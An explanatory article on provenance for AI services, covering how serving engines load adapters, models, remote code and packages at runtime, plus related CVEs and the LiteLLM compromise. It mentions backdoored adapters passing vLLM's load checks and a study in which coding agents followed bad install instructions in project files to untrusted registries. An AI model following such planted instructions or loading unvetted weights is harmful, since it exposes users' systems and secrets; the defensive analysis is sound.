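# Supply-chain provenance for AI models that load adapters, models and packages at runtime

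## What does an AI service consist of, and which records are meant to list its parts?

Supply-chain provenance is the record of where the parts of a piece of software came from, who made them, from what inputs and by what process. Engineers keep such records for ordinary programs largely to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects their software. An AI service has parts that ordinary software lacks, most importantly trained weights. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a model turns input into output.

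These parts usually pass through several teams. In a 2025 post on its security blog, Google described a three-stage process in which one team trains a large model on general data, another adjusts it for particular tasks, and a third builds the result into an application. These teams sometimes work for different companies. Between stages, the files sit on a model hub, a service such as Hugging Face that stores models for download, or in a company's own registry of approved components. The application can also keep fetching parts after its owners have built, reviewed and deployed it.

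### A document assistant and its parts

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers employees' questions about internal documents. Its engineers have packed the program into one container image, which bundles the software with the libraries and system files it needs. The assistant uses one base model, a full set of trained weights with 7 billion parameters. For specialised work, it also loads adapters, which are small files that change the base model's behaviour. The company has approved two adapters, one for contracts and one for support tickets. The assistant fetches a third, for tax questions, from a model hub when an employee first asks for it.

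| Part | What it does | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | Runs the model and handles incoming requests | Build |
| Python packages | Supply the mathematics, networking and file handling | Build |
| Loader code | Reads model files and sets the model up in memory | Build, except for Python files stored beside the model, which arrive with it |
| Base weights | Hold what the base model learned in training | Deploy |
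| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the numbered units the model works on | Deploy |
| Configuration | Gives the model's dimensions and default settings | Deploy |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions and messages into a single prompt | Deploy |
| Contracts and support adapters | Specialise the base model | Deploy |
| Tax adapter | Specialises the base model | Runtime |

Build time is when engineers assemble the image. Deploy time is when a cluster, the group of machines that runs the company's services, admits the image and starts it. Runtime is the period after that, while the service answers requests. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) recommends a separate check at each stage: scanning the image at build time, checking the deployment settings before the service starts, and monitoring processes and network traffic during runtime.

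Other companies would fill in the right-hand column differently. The assistant's base weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would make the image unwieldy, so these engineers store the weights separately and attach them at startup. A team with a smaller model might well copy the weights into the image, which would move that row to build time. The tokenizer, configuration and chat template are much smaller than the weights, but changing any of them can also change the assistant's answers.

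### Why adapters are small enough to swap

Most of the adapters discussed here use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, called weight matrices, by which it multiplies its input. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA leaves the original matrix $W$ untouched and learns a correction in the form of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W$:

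$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The developer chooses the rank $r$ to be far smaller than $d$ and $k$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction.

A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. Rank 16 is a realistic choice because it was the median among the 7,051 public adapters for seven base models that Kliukovkin (2026) counted in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*

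If the assistant's base model has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of this size, and the contracts adapter corrects all of them, the adapter has 128 pairs. Together they contain 16,777,216 numbers, as many as one full matrix. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about 34 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the base. The proportion varies with the size of the base and how many matrices the adapter changes. Red Hat trained a rank-16 adapter with 8.8 million parameters for a base model with half a billion. It came to 1.75% of the base and about 35 megabytes on disk.

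According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, which documents a widely used library for making and loading adapters, an adapter's two sets of matrices are stored with a configuration file that gives the rank, $\alpha$ and the list of matrices to correct. That file can also name the base model, but the documentation's own example leaves the field for an exact revision empty. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* describes an option that divides $\alpha$ by the square root of $r$ instead of by $r$. For an adapter with rank 16 and $\alpha$ of 32, turning that option on raises the multiplier from 2 to 8 without changing the weights file, so a record that covers only the weights file would not show the change.

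Kliukovkin explains that an engine can apply an adapter in two ways. It can add the correction to $W$ once, which adds no overhead per request but requires a full copy of the weights for that one adapter. Or it can leave $W$ unchanged and compute the correction separately for each request, so that many adapters share one base model in memory. The choice also affects record-keeping. Adding the correction to $W$ produces new weights that match neither the base file nor the adapter file. When the correction is computed separately, the base file doesn't change, so checking it gives the same result whichever adapter is active.

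Sharing a base model saves a lot of space. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, a 350-gigabyte model, would need about 35 terabytes as full copies but about 354 gigabytes as one base with 100 adapters. They also pointed out that an operator could swap adapters while the base stayed in the processor's memory. The swap would be too quick for an employee waiting for the tax adapter to notice. *Predictive-LoRA* (2025) reports that moving a rank-64 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model from a server's main memory to its graphics processor takes 28 to 45 milliseconds.

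Fast swapping makes it practical to fetch adapters on demand, but a company with two or three could load them all at startup. The pressure to fetch on demand comes from having many adapters. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, examined a week of traffic at an unnamed company with over a thousand adapters in production. For one of its base models, the five busiest adapters received more than 70% of requests, and each of the others received far less than 1%. Giving every rarely used adapter its own server would waste hardware. Keeping them all in every server's memory would also take a lot of space. The researchers estimate that 500 adapters for a 200-gigabyte base model take up about a terabyte. So each server holds one base model and some of the adapters, and fetches others when requests need them.

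Serving engines support this directly. In vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, a request selects an adapter by giving its name in place of a model's name. An operator can also configure vLLM to fetch an adapter it has not yet loaded, though vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* page warns against doing so in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. The document assistant's third adapter is fetched this way.

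### The records

A manifest is a file that declares in advance which components engineers intend a piece of software to use. The assistant has several. A requirements file names the Python packages, often with a range of acceptable versions. A lockfile lists the exact version of every package, including those that other packages need, and usually gives a hash for each. A deployment specification specifies which image the cluster should start and with which models and settings.

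A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on SBOMs with partner agencies in other countries. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) asks for each component's name, version, producer and hash, among other things, and for the relationships between components. It also asks the SBOM's author to state when in the software's life they made the list, such as before, during or after the build. Each new build or release should have a new SBOM.

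The CISA document applies to AI software but adds no fields specific to it. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the industry group SAFECode, warns that an ordinary SBOM for an AI system may contain nothing about its weights, training data or configuration. An AIBOM extends the list to models, datasets and the relations between them. CISA and its G7 partners have published separate guidance on what an AIBOM should contain. The guidance is voluntary, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

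Names and version numbers don't reliably identify a file, since someone can put different contents under the same name. A digest is more reliable. It is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length and makes it infeasible to find two files with the same string. With SHA-256, a common hash function, "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. A 14-gigabyte weights file also gives a 64-character string. Engineers pin a component when they refer to it by its digest, so that their software rejects anything else.

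A signature connects a file's digest to a person or organisation. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed that digest. If a single byte of the file changes, the digest changes and the check fails.

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact or a machine. A provenance attestation might state which training job produced the adapter with a given digest, and which base model and dataset that job used. Red Hat recommends that companies record and sign roughly this information for every adapter. A hardware attestation is a report about the software running on a machine, signed by the machine's processor with a key that the processor's manufacturer built in.

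### What a check can establish

Trust in a model can refer to at least four properties. Integrity means the bytes are the right ones, for example that the tax adapter in memory has the digest the company expected. Authenticity means a known party vouched for those bytes, such as a contractor whose signature verifies. Provenance is knowledge of how the contractor made the adapter, including which base model and tax documents were used. Safety means the adapter behaves well when employees use it.

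An adapter can have some of these properties without the others. A perfect copy of a file from an unknown source has only integrity. A signed adapter has authenticity even if the contractor kept no record of the training data. An honest contractor can sign an adapter, document every step of its training and deliver it intact, but still have trained it on tax rules that were two years out of date. The assistant would then give wrong answers. Conversely, an anonymous, unsigned adapter may be harmless and answer tax questions well.

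Integrity, authenticity and provenance are facts about a file's past, and records and cryptography can supply evidence for them, but that evidence depends on assumptions. In its post, Google argues for signing on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, because a signature applied to a model after tampering will still verify. Safety is harder to establish because it concerns what the model will do with inputs that nobody has tried yet. Reading the file reveals little about this, and Google describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights". Testing can find bad behaviour, and a good record of the training data can show where to look for it. A matching digest doesn't help find bad behaviour, but it confirms that the adapter the company is about to load is the one it tested.

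### The list and the running service

A running AI service can load code or weights that aren't on the list its reviewers approved. Suppose the company's reviewers approve an image with a particular digest, one base model and two adapters. When someone in finance first asks a tax question, the service loads a file the reviewers never saw. The image hasn't changed, so its digest still matches, its signature still verifies and its SBOM still accurately describes the build. VentureBeat contrasts software dependencies, which engineers choose at build time, with model dependencies, which may be chosen only while the service runs. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a service can also install Python packages at startup or later.

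## How do models and adapters get into a service that is already running?

Operators load adapters into running services mainly to save hardware, since many rarely used adapters can share one base model. For example, a software company might train an adapter for each of its 300 business customers and load each one only when its customer sends a request. *Lora Dynamic Loading*, a guide to AIBrix, an open-source system for running models on clusters, also gives shorter startup times as a reason.

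In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring program grades them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The answers should come from fairly recent weights, so the trainer keeps sending new versions to the engine that produces the answers. Restarting the engine for every version would waste much of the training time.

The serving engine vLLM can load an adapter in four ways, which differ in who picks the file and how much of that choice engineers write down beforehand.

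### Adapters named at startup

An operator can list adapters in the command that starts vLLM, giving each a name and a path after the option `--lora-modules`. The document assistant loads its contracts and support adapters this way. The command is normally in the deployment specification, where a reviewer can read it. If a listed adapter fails to load, the server stops with an error.

The path doesn't always lead to a local file. According to its source code, vLLM uses an absolute path, such as `/adapters/contracts`, exactly as written. With a relative path, such as `adapters/contracts`, it looks on the local disk first. If it finds nothing there, it treats the path as the name of a Hugging Face repository and downloads that, without specifying a revision. So with a relative path, vLLM could download a stranger's public repository if the company's storage failed to attach, whereas with an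 absolute path the load would fail. An environment variable switches these downloads to another company's hub, ModelScope, so the same path in the start command can refer to files on either service.

After loading an adapter, vLLM logs its name and path. It also lists the adapter at `/v1/models`, where clients can see the available models. Each entry gives a name, a path and a parent model, but no digest. If the operator hasn't specified the parent, vLLM fills in the name of the base model it is serving, so the parent field is poor evidence of which base model the adapter was trained on.

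### Load commands sent to a running server

If an operator enables adapters and sets the variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` to true, vLLM opens two endpoints, which are addresses where a server accepts a particular kind of request. One loads adapters and the other unloads them. Whoever sends the load command chooses the adapter's name and its path, which can be a Hugging Face repository. The deployment specification shows that runtime loading is on, but not which adapters the server will load.

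vLLM makes three checks. The command must contain a name and a path, the name must not already be in use, and the engine must be able to load the files. It doesn't compare the files with a list of approved digests or look for a signature. A backdoored adapter like the one that Red Hat demonstrated on vLLM can meet all three conditions. Even a successful load doesn't show that the adapter works. For some models, the sender can declare which of two layouts the adapter's weights use, and vLLM warns that a wrong declaration produces garbage output with no error at load time.

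vLLM's documentation now warns more firmly against using the feature in production. An earlier version of the page called it "risky as users may participate in model adapter management". The current version says it "should not be used in production", except in the isolated, trusted environments mentioned earlier. vLLM's *Security* calls dynamic loading "not a secure operation" and advises operators to let only trusted administrators reach the two endpoints. The server's optional API key, a password that client programs send with each request, doesn't separate administrators from users because the same key opens both the chat endpoint and the loading endpoint. A client that may ask questions may therefore also load adapters unless something in front of the server blocks it.

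vLLM logs a load command with the same line as a startup load, which gives the adapter's name and path but not who sent the command. An unload command removes the adapter from the `/v1/models` list, and vLLM logs only the adapter's name. Once an adapter has been loaded and unloaded, those two lines are the only record of it in vLLM's own log. Both are informational messages, so an operator who keeps only warnings and errors will have neither.

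### Adapters looked up when a request names them

A resolver plugin is code that vLLM runs when a request names a model it hasn't loaded. According to vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins*, the resolver looks for a matching adapter, checks its configuration file and loads it. The server then answers the request and keeps the adapter for later ones. Users can therefore choose which adapter the server loads from the locations the operator allows.

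vLLM comes with a resolver for a local directory and another for Hugging Face. The directory resolver treats the requested name as the name of a folder. Anyone who can write to that directory can therefore make a new adapter available without touching the server's settings. For the Hugging Face resolver, the operator lists permitted repositories, and a request can name any folder inside them that contains an adapter configuration. Approving a repository thus approves every adapter in it, including those that its owner adds later. According to the code of vLLM, the server remembers which folders it found when it first inspected a repository, so it may not find a new one until it restarts.

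Operators can also write their own resolvers, and the vLLM page includes an example that fetches adapters from Amazon's S3 storage service. If there are several resolvers, vLLM tries them in turn until an adapter loads, so the same name can load a file from the local disk at one time and from a storage bucket at another.

vLLM's built-in resolvers require two fields in the adapter's configuration file to match what the server expects. The type must be LoRA, and the base model's name must match the model the server is running. The name check catches an adapter meant for another model. But the adapter's author writes both fields, so they are not evidence of where the file came from. The engine also rejects an adapter whose rank exceeds the operator's limit, because it has reserved memory only for ranks up to that limit.

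vLLM's documentation calls remote downloads "insecure and not intended for use in production environments". The Hugging Face resolver is off unless the operator enables it by name, and at startup it logs a similar warning and the permitted repositories. When a resolver loads an adapter, vLLM logs the adapter's name and the kind of resolver, but not the path, which it does log for a load command.

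### New weights under an old name

Normally, vLLM rejects a load command if another adapter already has the requested name. The `load_inplace` setting instead replaces the old adapter with the new one while the server keeps running. According to vLLM, such replacements are common in reinforcement learning.

The replacement keeps the old adapter's name and internal number, and vLLM's code logs the same message as for a first load. If the trainer saves each version to a new path, the path distinguishes them. If it overwrites the files at one path, the log lines differ only in their timestamps, and the entry in the `/v1/models` list doesn't change.

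A trainer that sends an update every minute produces 1,440 versions a day under one name. This may do little harm during training, since the training program can keep its own record of versions, but it is more of a problem in a service that people rely on. Suppose the contracts adapter gives bad advice at 11:20 and someone replaces it at 11:30. An investigator would have to work out from the timestamps which weights gave the advice, and could test them only if someone had kept the old files.

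### Engines that let the request choose

LoRAX, an engine from Predibase, requires operators to declare less in advance than vLLM does. According to Predibase, a request can specify both the adapter and its source, which can be Hugging Face (the default), Predibase's own hosting service, an S3 bucket or a local path. With vLLM's resolvers, users can choose only from stores that an operator has configured. LoRAX's main requirement is that the adapter was trained on the server's base model, though private repositories and buckets also require credentials.

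A LoRAX request can also merge several adapters for a single answer. A reviewer might have approved each one without testing the combination.

Ray Serve, a framework that can run vLLM on many machines, falls between these two designs. The configuration in Ray's *Multi-LoRA deployment* declares one storage path, and each folder under that path is an adapter. Ray loads an adapter the first time a request includes its folder name. Anyone who can write to that storage can therefore add an adapter without editing the configuration. NVIDIA's NIM, a packaged model server, works similarly even for adapters loaded at startup. According to NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, it reads them from a directory, so the directory's contents determine what the server loads.

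Ray sends each request to one of several running copies of the service. Each copy keeps a limited number of adapters and drops the least recently used one when it needs room. Two copies with identical configurations can therefore hold different adapters at the same time, and a record taken from one would then be wrong for the other. Anyscale's *Deploy multi-LoRA adapters on LLMs*, a guide from the company behind Ray, also suggests letting application code choose an adapter based on the task, the user or the content of the message. The wording of an employee's question can then determine which file the service loads.

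### Engines that declare adapters to the cluster

AIBrix, NVIDIA's Dynamo and AMD's AIM Engine list individual adapters in the cluster's own records, unlike LoRAX and Ray Serve when set up as described above. All three work with Kubernetes, widely used software for running containers on clusters. Engineers describe what they want in a short file, Kubernetes stores the description as an object, and a program called a controller carries it out. KServe, another serving system for Kubernetes, has a field for adapters inside the object that describes the whole service, as KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService* shows.

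In Dynamo, a DynamoModel object gives the adapter's name, its base model and the address of its files. According to NVIDIA's *Managing Models with DynamoModel*, the controller finds every pod, or running copy, that serves the base model and tells each one to load the adapter. If some fail, it tries again every 30 seconds. The object's status shows which pods are ready, so an engineer can see both what the company asked for and where loading succeeded. But Dynamo also accepts load commands sent directly to a pod, which need no object in the cluster. NVIDIA's Dynamo guide documents both methods and tells operators to keep the port for direct commands on a trusted administrative network. In NVIDIA's description of the interface, the reply to a direct command contains the adapter's name and an ID number but no digest.

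AIBrix has a similar object, and its controller records when the adapter passed through stages such as loading and running. However, the controller loads adapters through vLLM's runtime loading feature, so AIBrix requires operators to turn on the same variable that opens vLLM's load endpoint. Anyone who can reach that endpoint can then add an adapter that no object declares. AIBrix's guide recommends this setup for production, but vLLM advises against it outside an isolated and trusted environment. An operator could follow both recommendations by putting the pods on a private network and blocking load commands from everyone except the controller.

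According to AMD's AIM Engine documentation, each adapter has its own object, which specifies the adapter's source and base model. A separate job downloads the adapter's files into a folder reserved for one service. The service's container can read only that folder, so it can't load adapters declared for another service. Operators can choose either a fixed list of adapters or a list they can edit while the service runs.

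In the release that AMD describes, the status covers only files on disk. It can show that an adapter has finished downloading, but the engine doesn't yet report whether it loaded or rejected the adapter. If the container isn't watching for changes, deleting an adapter removes its files, but the running process keeps the weights in memory until it restarts. During that time, the declaration lists fewer adapters than the service can use.

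All of these objects record what engineers asked for. The examples from NVIDIA, AIBrix and AMD identify an adapter by name and address, without a digest. Dynamo lets engineers add a revision to a Hugging Face address but doesn't require one. If someone replaces the files at an S3 address, the object stays the same.

### Whole models

A service can also download its base model after engineers have built and approved the image. The command that starts vLLM usually includes a model name, and vLLM downloads the model's files if they aren't already on the machine. The name can be set outside the image. NVIDIA's Dynamo guide puts it among the arguments in the deployment specification, and other teams put it in a configuration file or an environment variable. Changing one line of settings can then make the same image, with the same digest, serve a different model.

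The download may happen long after the original deployment. If a cluster adds two pods during a busy afternoon and they have no saved copy of the weights, they will download the model then, even if no engineer is working on the service. The model's repository may also contain Python code that runs when the model loads.

Loading an adapter can also load a base model. Hugging Face's PEFT library includes a loader that needs only the adapter's location. It reads the base model's name from the adapter's configuration file and loads that model, downloading it if necessary. A 34-megabyte adapter can therefore cause a program to download 14 gigabytes of weights from a repository that the adapter's author chose. vLLM's resolvers use that name only for comparison, because the base model is already running.

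Reinforcement learning can also change the base weights in a running server. vLLM has an `/update_weights` endpoint for this, which it lists among the endpoints that don't require the API key even when an operator has set one. After an update, the weights in memory no longer match the files the server read at startup.

### The tax adapter from request to memory

Suppose a contractor keeps the document assistant's tax adapter on Hugging Face, in the `tax` folder of a repository called `example-tax/adapters`. The company's engineers have enabled the Hugging Face resolver and added this repository to its list. The table shows how the code of vLLM and its resolver handles the first tax question.

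| What happens | What vLLM records |
|---|---|
| The assistant's application code identifies a tax question and sends a request naming `example-tax/adapters/tax` | Nothing about why the application chose this adapter |
| vLLM finds no loaded adapter with that name and passes the name to the resolver | Nothing |
| The resolver finds the repository on its list and asks Hugging Face which folders contain adapters | Nothing in the log; the folder list stays in memory |
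| The resolver downloads the current contents of the `tax` folder | No version or digest in the log; the files go into a local download cache |
| The resolver compares the adapter's type and base-model name with what it expects | Nothing, whether or not they match |
| The engine reads the weights and prepares them for use on the graphics processor | A log line with the adapter's name and the kind of resolver, and an entry in the `/v1/models` list |
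| The model answers the question | The adapter's name, in the response |

The version can still be recovered for a while. Hugging Face's download software names its cache folders after the commit, the identifier of an exact version of a repository. The resolver passes the full local path to the engine, so the entry in the `/v1/models` list includes the commit. If an administrator instead loads the adapter with a direct command and gives only the repository's name, the list shows only that name.

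This evidence is easy to lose because the list exists only in memory and disappears when the server restarts. The cache disappears too if it is on the container's temporary disk. If the adapter fails the check of its type and base model, the application receives an error message that the adapter doesn't exist, even though its files are now on the company's machine.

Later tax questions use the adapter already in memory, and the resolver does nothing. After a restart, the next tax question starts the process again. If the contractor has updated the repository by then, the service may load different weights, and the new log line will differ from the old one only in its timestamp.

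## How does undeclared code get in when a model is loaded or a package installed?

While weights can change the document assistant's answers, code can also copy the company's documents or send its passwords to an outside server. Code can enter through Python files in a model's repository or through software packages that a service installs after its build.

### Why models come with Python files

A model's weights don include the code needed to run them. For established architectures, that code is in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. A new architecture may need something the library lacks, such as a new way of tracking word order. Its developers can then put their own Python files, known as remote code, beside the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) that without these files, users would have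 to rebuild the architecture themselves.

Hugging Face's *Customizing models* describes how the Transformers library finds this code. The developer writes one Python class for the model's configuration and another for the model itself. The `auto_map` field in the repository's configuration file specifies which class to use for each purpose. When a program loads the model, Transformers reads this field, then fetches and imports the file that contains the class. Python executes files when it imports them, so the developer's code runs before the model produces any output. An `auto_map` entry can also include a repository name, so the code can be in a different repository from the weights.

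Transformers loads a model that depends on custom code from its repository only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The setting lets the code run but doesn't check who wrote it or limit what it can do. The code runs with the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts. Hugging Face's *Loading models* advises caution even though the hub scans every repository for malware, and recommends pinning the model to a commit.

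Suppose the company replaces the assistant's base model with a newer one that needs custom code. An engineer adds `--trust-remote-code` to the command that starts vLLM. A reviewer can see this flag in the deployment specification, but not the Python files it allows vLLM to run.

Some developers misunderstand the setting. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 forum posts, bug reports and code proposals about it and its equivalent in PyTorch, another machine-learning library. Many users thought the setting only let the library read a model's metadata. Others thought that pinning a revision also turned trust on, or the reverse.

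### How much custom code there is, and what scanners find in it

The same study covered five model hubs. On Hugging Face, by far the largest, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) had custom code. The study counted a repository if it had the hub's `custom_code` tag or contained files with characteristic names, so some of these models may load without running any custom code. But the share of repositories is a poor guide to how much these models are used. The study's example of a model with custom code is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models. The number of new repositories with custom code on Hugging Face rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

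Model repositories also contain old scripts and utilities that the loader never uses. To exclude these, the researchers started from the files that the loader opens and traced which functions they could call. Of 128,487 Python files across the five hubs, 67,009 could run during loading. The true number may be somewhat higher, because this kind of tracing can miss imports that a Python program chooses while it runs.

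The researchers then ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories, and none reported anything in the reachable code. These tools mainly inspect serialized model files, which can hide harmful instructions among the weights, so a clean result is weak evidence that the Python files stored alongside them are safe.

Tools that read source code did report problems, though most were minor. One tool, Bandit, flagged 2,824 (7.7%) of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. About 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, which programmers often use to check for errors and which pose little risk by themselves. Such findings are code smells (signs of careless programming), not evidence of malware. Bandit also reported 3,803 unsafe downloads from Hugging Face. These were less common but matter more for provenance, because they show that a model's Python files can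 fetch further files that no one has listed.

Semgrep, another code analyser, flagged fewer repositories on Hugging Face (1,691) but found more serious weaknesses. About 65% of the weaknesses it classified involved reading file formats that can execute code. Such code may be written without malicious intent, but an attacker could exploit it by supplying a harmful file. The researchers also searched for known malware signatures, which matched 2,562 repositories. However, 83% of the matches were for a 3D graphics format, and the researchers found no clear evidence of malware. New or well-disguised malware could still have escaped this search.

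As of October 2025, none of the five hubs offered a comprehensive sandbox, a restricted environment where a model's code can run without access to the rest of the machine. Operators who want one have to build it themselves.

### When turning trust off did not stop the code

An operator who leaves `trust_remote_code` off expects no Python from a model's repository to run. In vLLM, such code could run anyway because of three flaws, each of which has a CVE number (a public identifier for a known vulnerability).

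OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes CVE-2025-66448. The flaw was in vLLM's configuration code for one family of models that handle both images and text. This code fetched and ran the class named in an `auto_map` entry without checking the trust setting. The entry could point to a second repository, so a company could review the repository it meant to load, find no harmful code, and still run harmful code from the second one. Version 0.11.1 of vLLM fixed the flaw.

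NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026), a record in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a broader flaw. vLLM also followed `auto_map` entries while choosing a model class at startup, again without checking whether the operator had allowed remote code. The code ran before the server accepted any requests, so an attacker who could influence the model's files didn't need access to the API, and passwords or firewalls in front of it would not have helped. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0.

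Both fixes left a separate problem in place. Two vLLM files, which support the NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5 models, hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True` when loading parts of the model, which overrode the operator's choice. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) lists this flaw as CVE-2026-27893 and gives 0.18.0 as the first fixed version.

NVD's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) almost certainly describes the same flaw. It lists the same two files and the same hardcoded value, and also describes the problem as an incomplete fix of the two earlier ones. GitHub's advisory database published the first record in March 2026, and the second came in May through huntr.dev, a site where researchers report bugs. Neither record refers to the other, so a company that counts CVE numbers would count one flaw twice. Someone who read only the May record would learn that version 0.14.1 was vulnerable but not which version fixed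 it.

A company that upgraded to 0.11.1 to fix the first flaw was still running a version with the other two. So a deployment specification with trust turned off is good evidence only together with the engine's version, and only for known flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* recommends loading only trusted models and blocking access to untrusted repositories. Those measures limit which code can get in, and they don't depend on vLLM's trust setting working correctly.

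### Packages installed after the build

Python programs usually get packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), using an installer called pip. JavaScript programs use a similar registry, npm. Installing a package can run code that the package's author wrote, so a service can run a stranger's code before it uses the package.

Some containers install packages each time they start. Suppose the assistant's startup script installs a document-parsing package and specifies only "version 2.0 or later". A pod that starts on Monday may get version 2.3 and one that starts on Thursday may get 2.4, even though both run images with the same digest.

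Custom model code may import packages that the image doesn't contain, and the model's repository may list them in a requirements file without exact versions. Pinning the model to a commit keeps that list from changing, but pip still selects the package versions at installation.

Undeclared code can also get in through tool servers. Many AI applications use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to tools such as a calendar or a database. A small program called an MCP server provides each tool. Users often start one with a package runner such as npx, which downloads a package from npm if necessary and runs it immediately. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that this runs code from a public registry with the user's full permissions. It also warns that users may wrongly take a listing in the MCP registry as a sign that someone has vetted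 the server.

An MCP server running on another company's machine can change without anyone installing anything. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertised, two in five silently. Another 370 had kept their names but moved to a different host.

AI coding agents, which write code and run commands on a user's behalf, can install packages too. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested what agents do when asked to set up Python projects whose documentation contains bad installation instructions. The tests covered twelve scenarios and nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that lets the model run commands. The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings of package names, but when a project's files directed them to an untrusted registry, nearly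 all of them installed from it.

The harness mattered as much as the model. In one test with an untrusted registry, changing only the harness cut detection of the problem from 10 of 10 runs to 9 of 30. In a close variant of the test, detection changed from none of 10 runs to all 10. So a company can't safely assume that a model that was careful in one product will be careful in another. None of the harnesses automatically checked package names, sources or versions. Adding such a check before installation closed most of the gap. The agents tested were setting up development projects, so the detection rates may not apply to agents inside a production service. But an agent with permission to install packages there could make the same mistakes.

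Agents also choose packages when they propose changes to existing software. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, studied 117,062 dependency changes by agents and people. Agents chose a version already known to be vulnerable in 2.46% of cases. All of these changes were in pull requests, which a reviewer can reject, but there may be no reviewer when an agent installs a package in a running service.

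### Package names that models invent

When a language model writes code, it sometimes refers to a package that doesn't exist. Installing it normally fails, but if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 the same set of nearly 40,000 Python and JavaScript programming prompts. Churilov then looked up the package names they suggested in PyPI and npm, using two methods for each registry. A name counted as invented if neither method found it in either of two rounds at least 12 hours apart, or if its package appeared only after the model suggested it.

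Depending on the model, 3.63% to 5.02% of package mentions referred to invented packages. These November 2026 figures replace higher ones from earlier versions of the paper, which had counted some correct import statements as mistakes. A 2024 study with the same prompts found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open-weight model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%, within the range of the closed models.

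Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average package hallucination rate of 39.2% across four programming languages for a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The prompts and languages differed from Churilov's, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to matter to a company that runs a small coding model on its own machines.

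Most invented names are harmless because no one has registered them. Of the 2,282 that Churilov found, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. At least one of those packages contained malware, and npm removed it. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the registries took them down.

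Churilov tested single answers from models that couldn't search the web. An agent that looks up packages before installing them might invent fewer names. But checking only that a package exists wouldn't protect it from an attacker who had already registered the invented name.

### The LiteLLM compromise

A real package with a correctly spelled name can also turn harmful. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use models from many companies through one interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a server the attackers controlled.

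In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in their own build system. The system fetched Trivy without pinning it to a fixed version and so picked up a compromised copy. It also kept the credentials for publishing LiteLLM where the scanner could read them. The attackers used those credentials to upload packages directly to PyPI. They didn't change LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

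Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM ran its malware only when a program loaded the package's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 ran it every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. The research company FutureSearch discovered the attack when a bug in the malware crashed a computer. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that nobody at the company had chosen to install version 1.82.8, and that an MCP plugin in a code editor had pulled it in as a dependency of another package.

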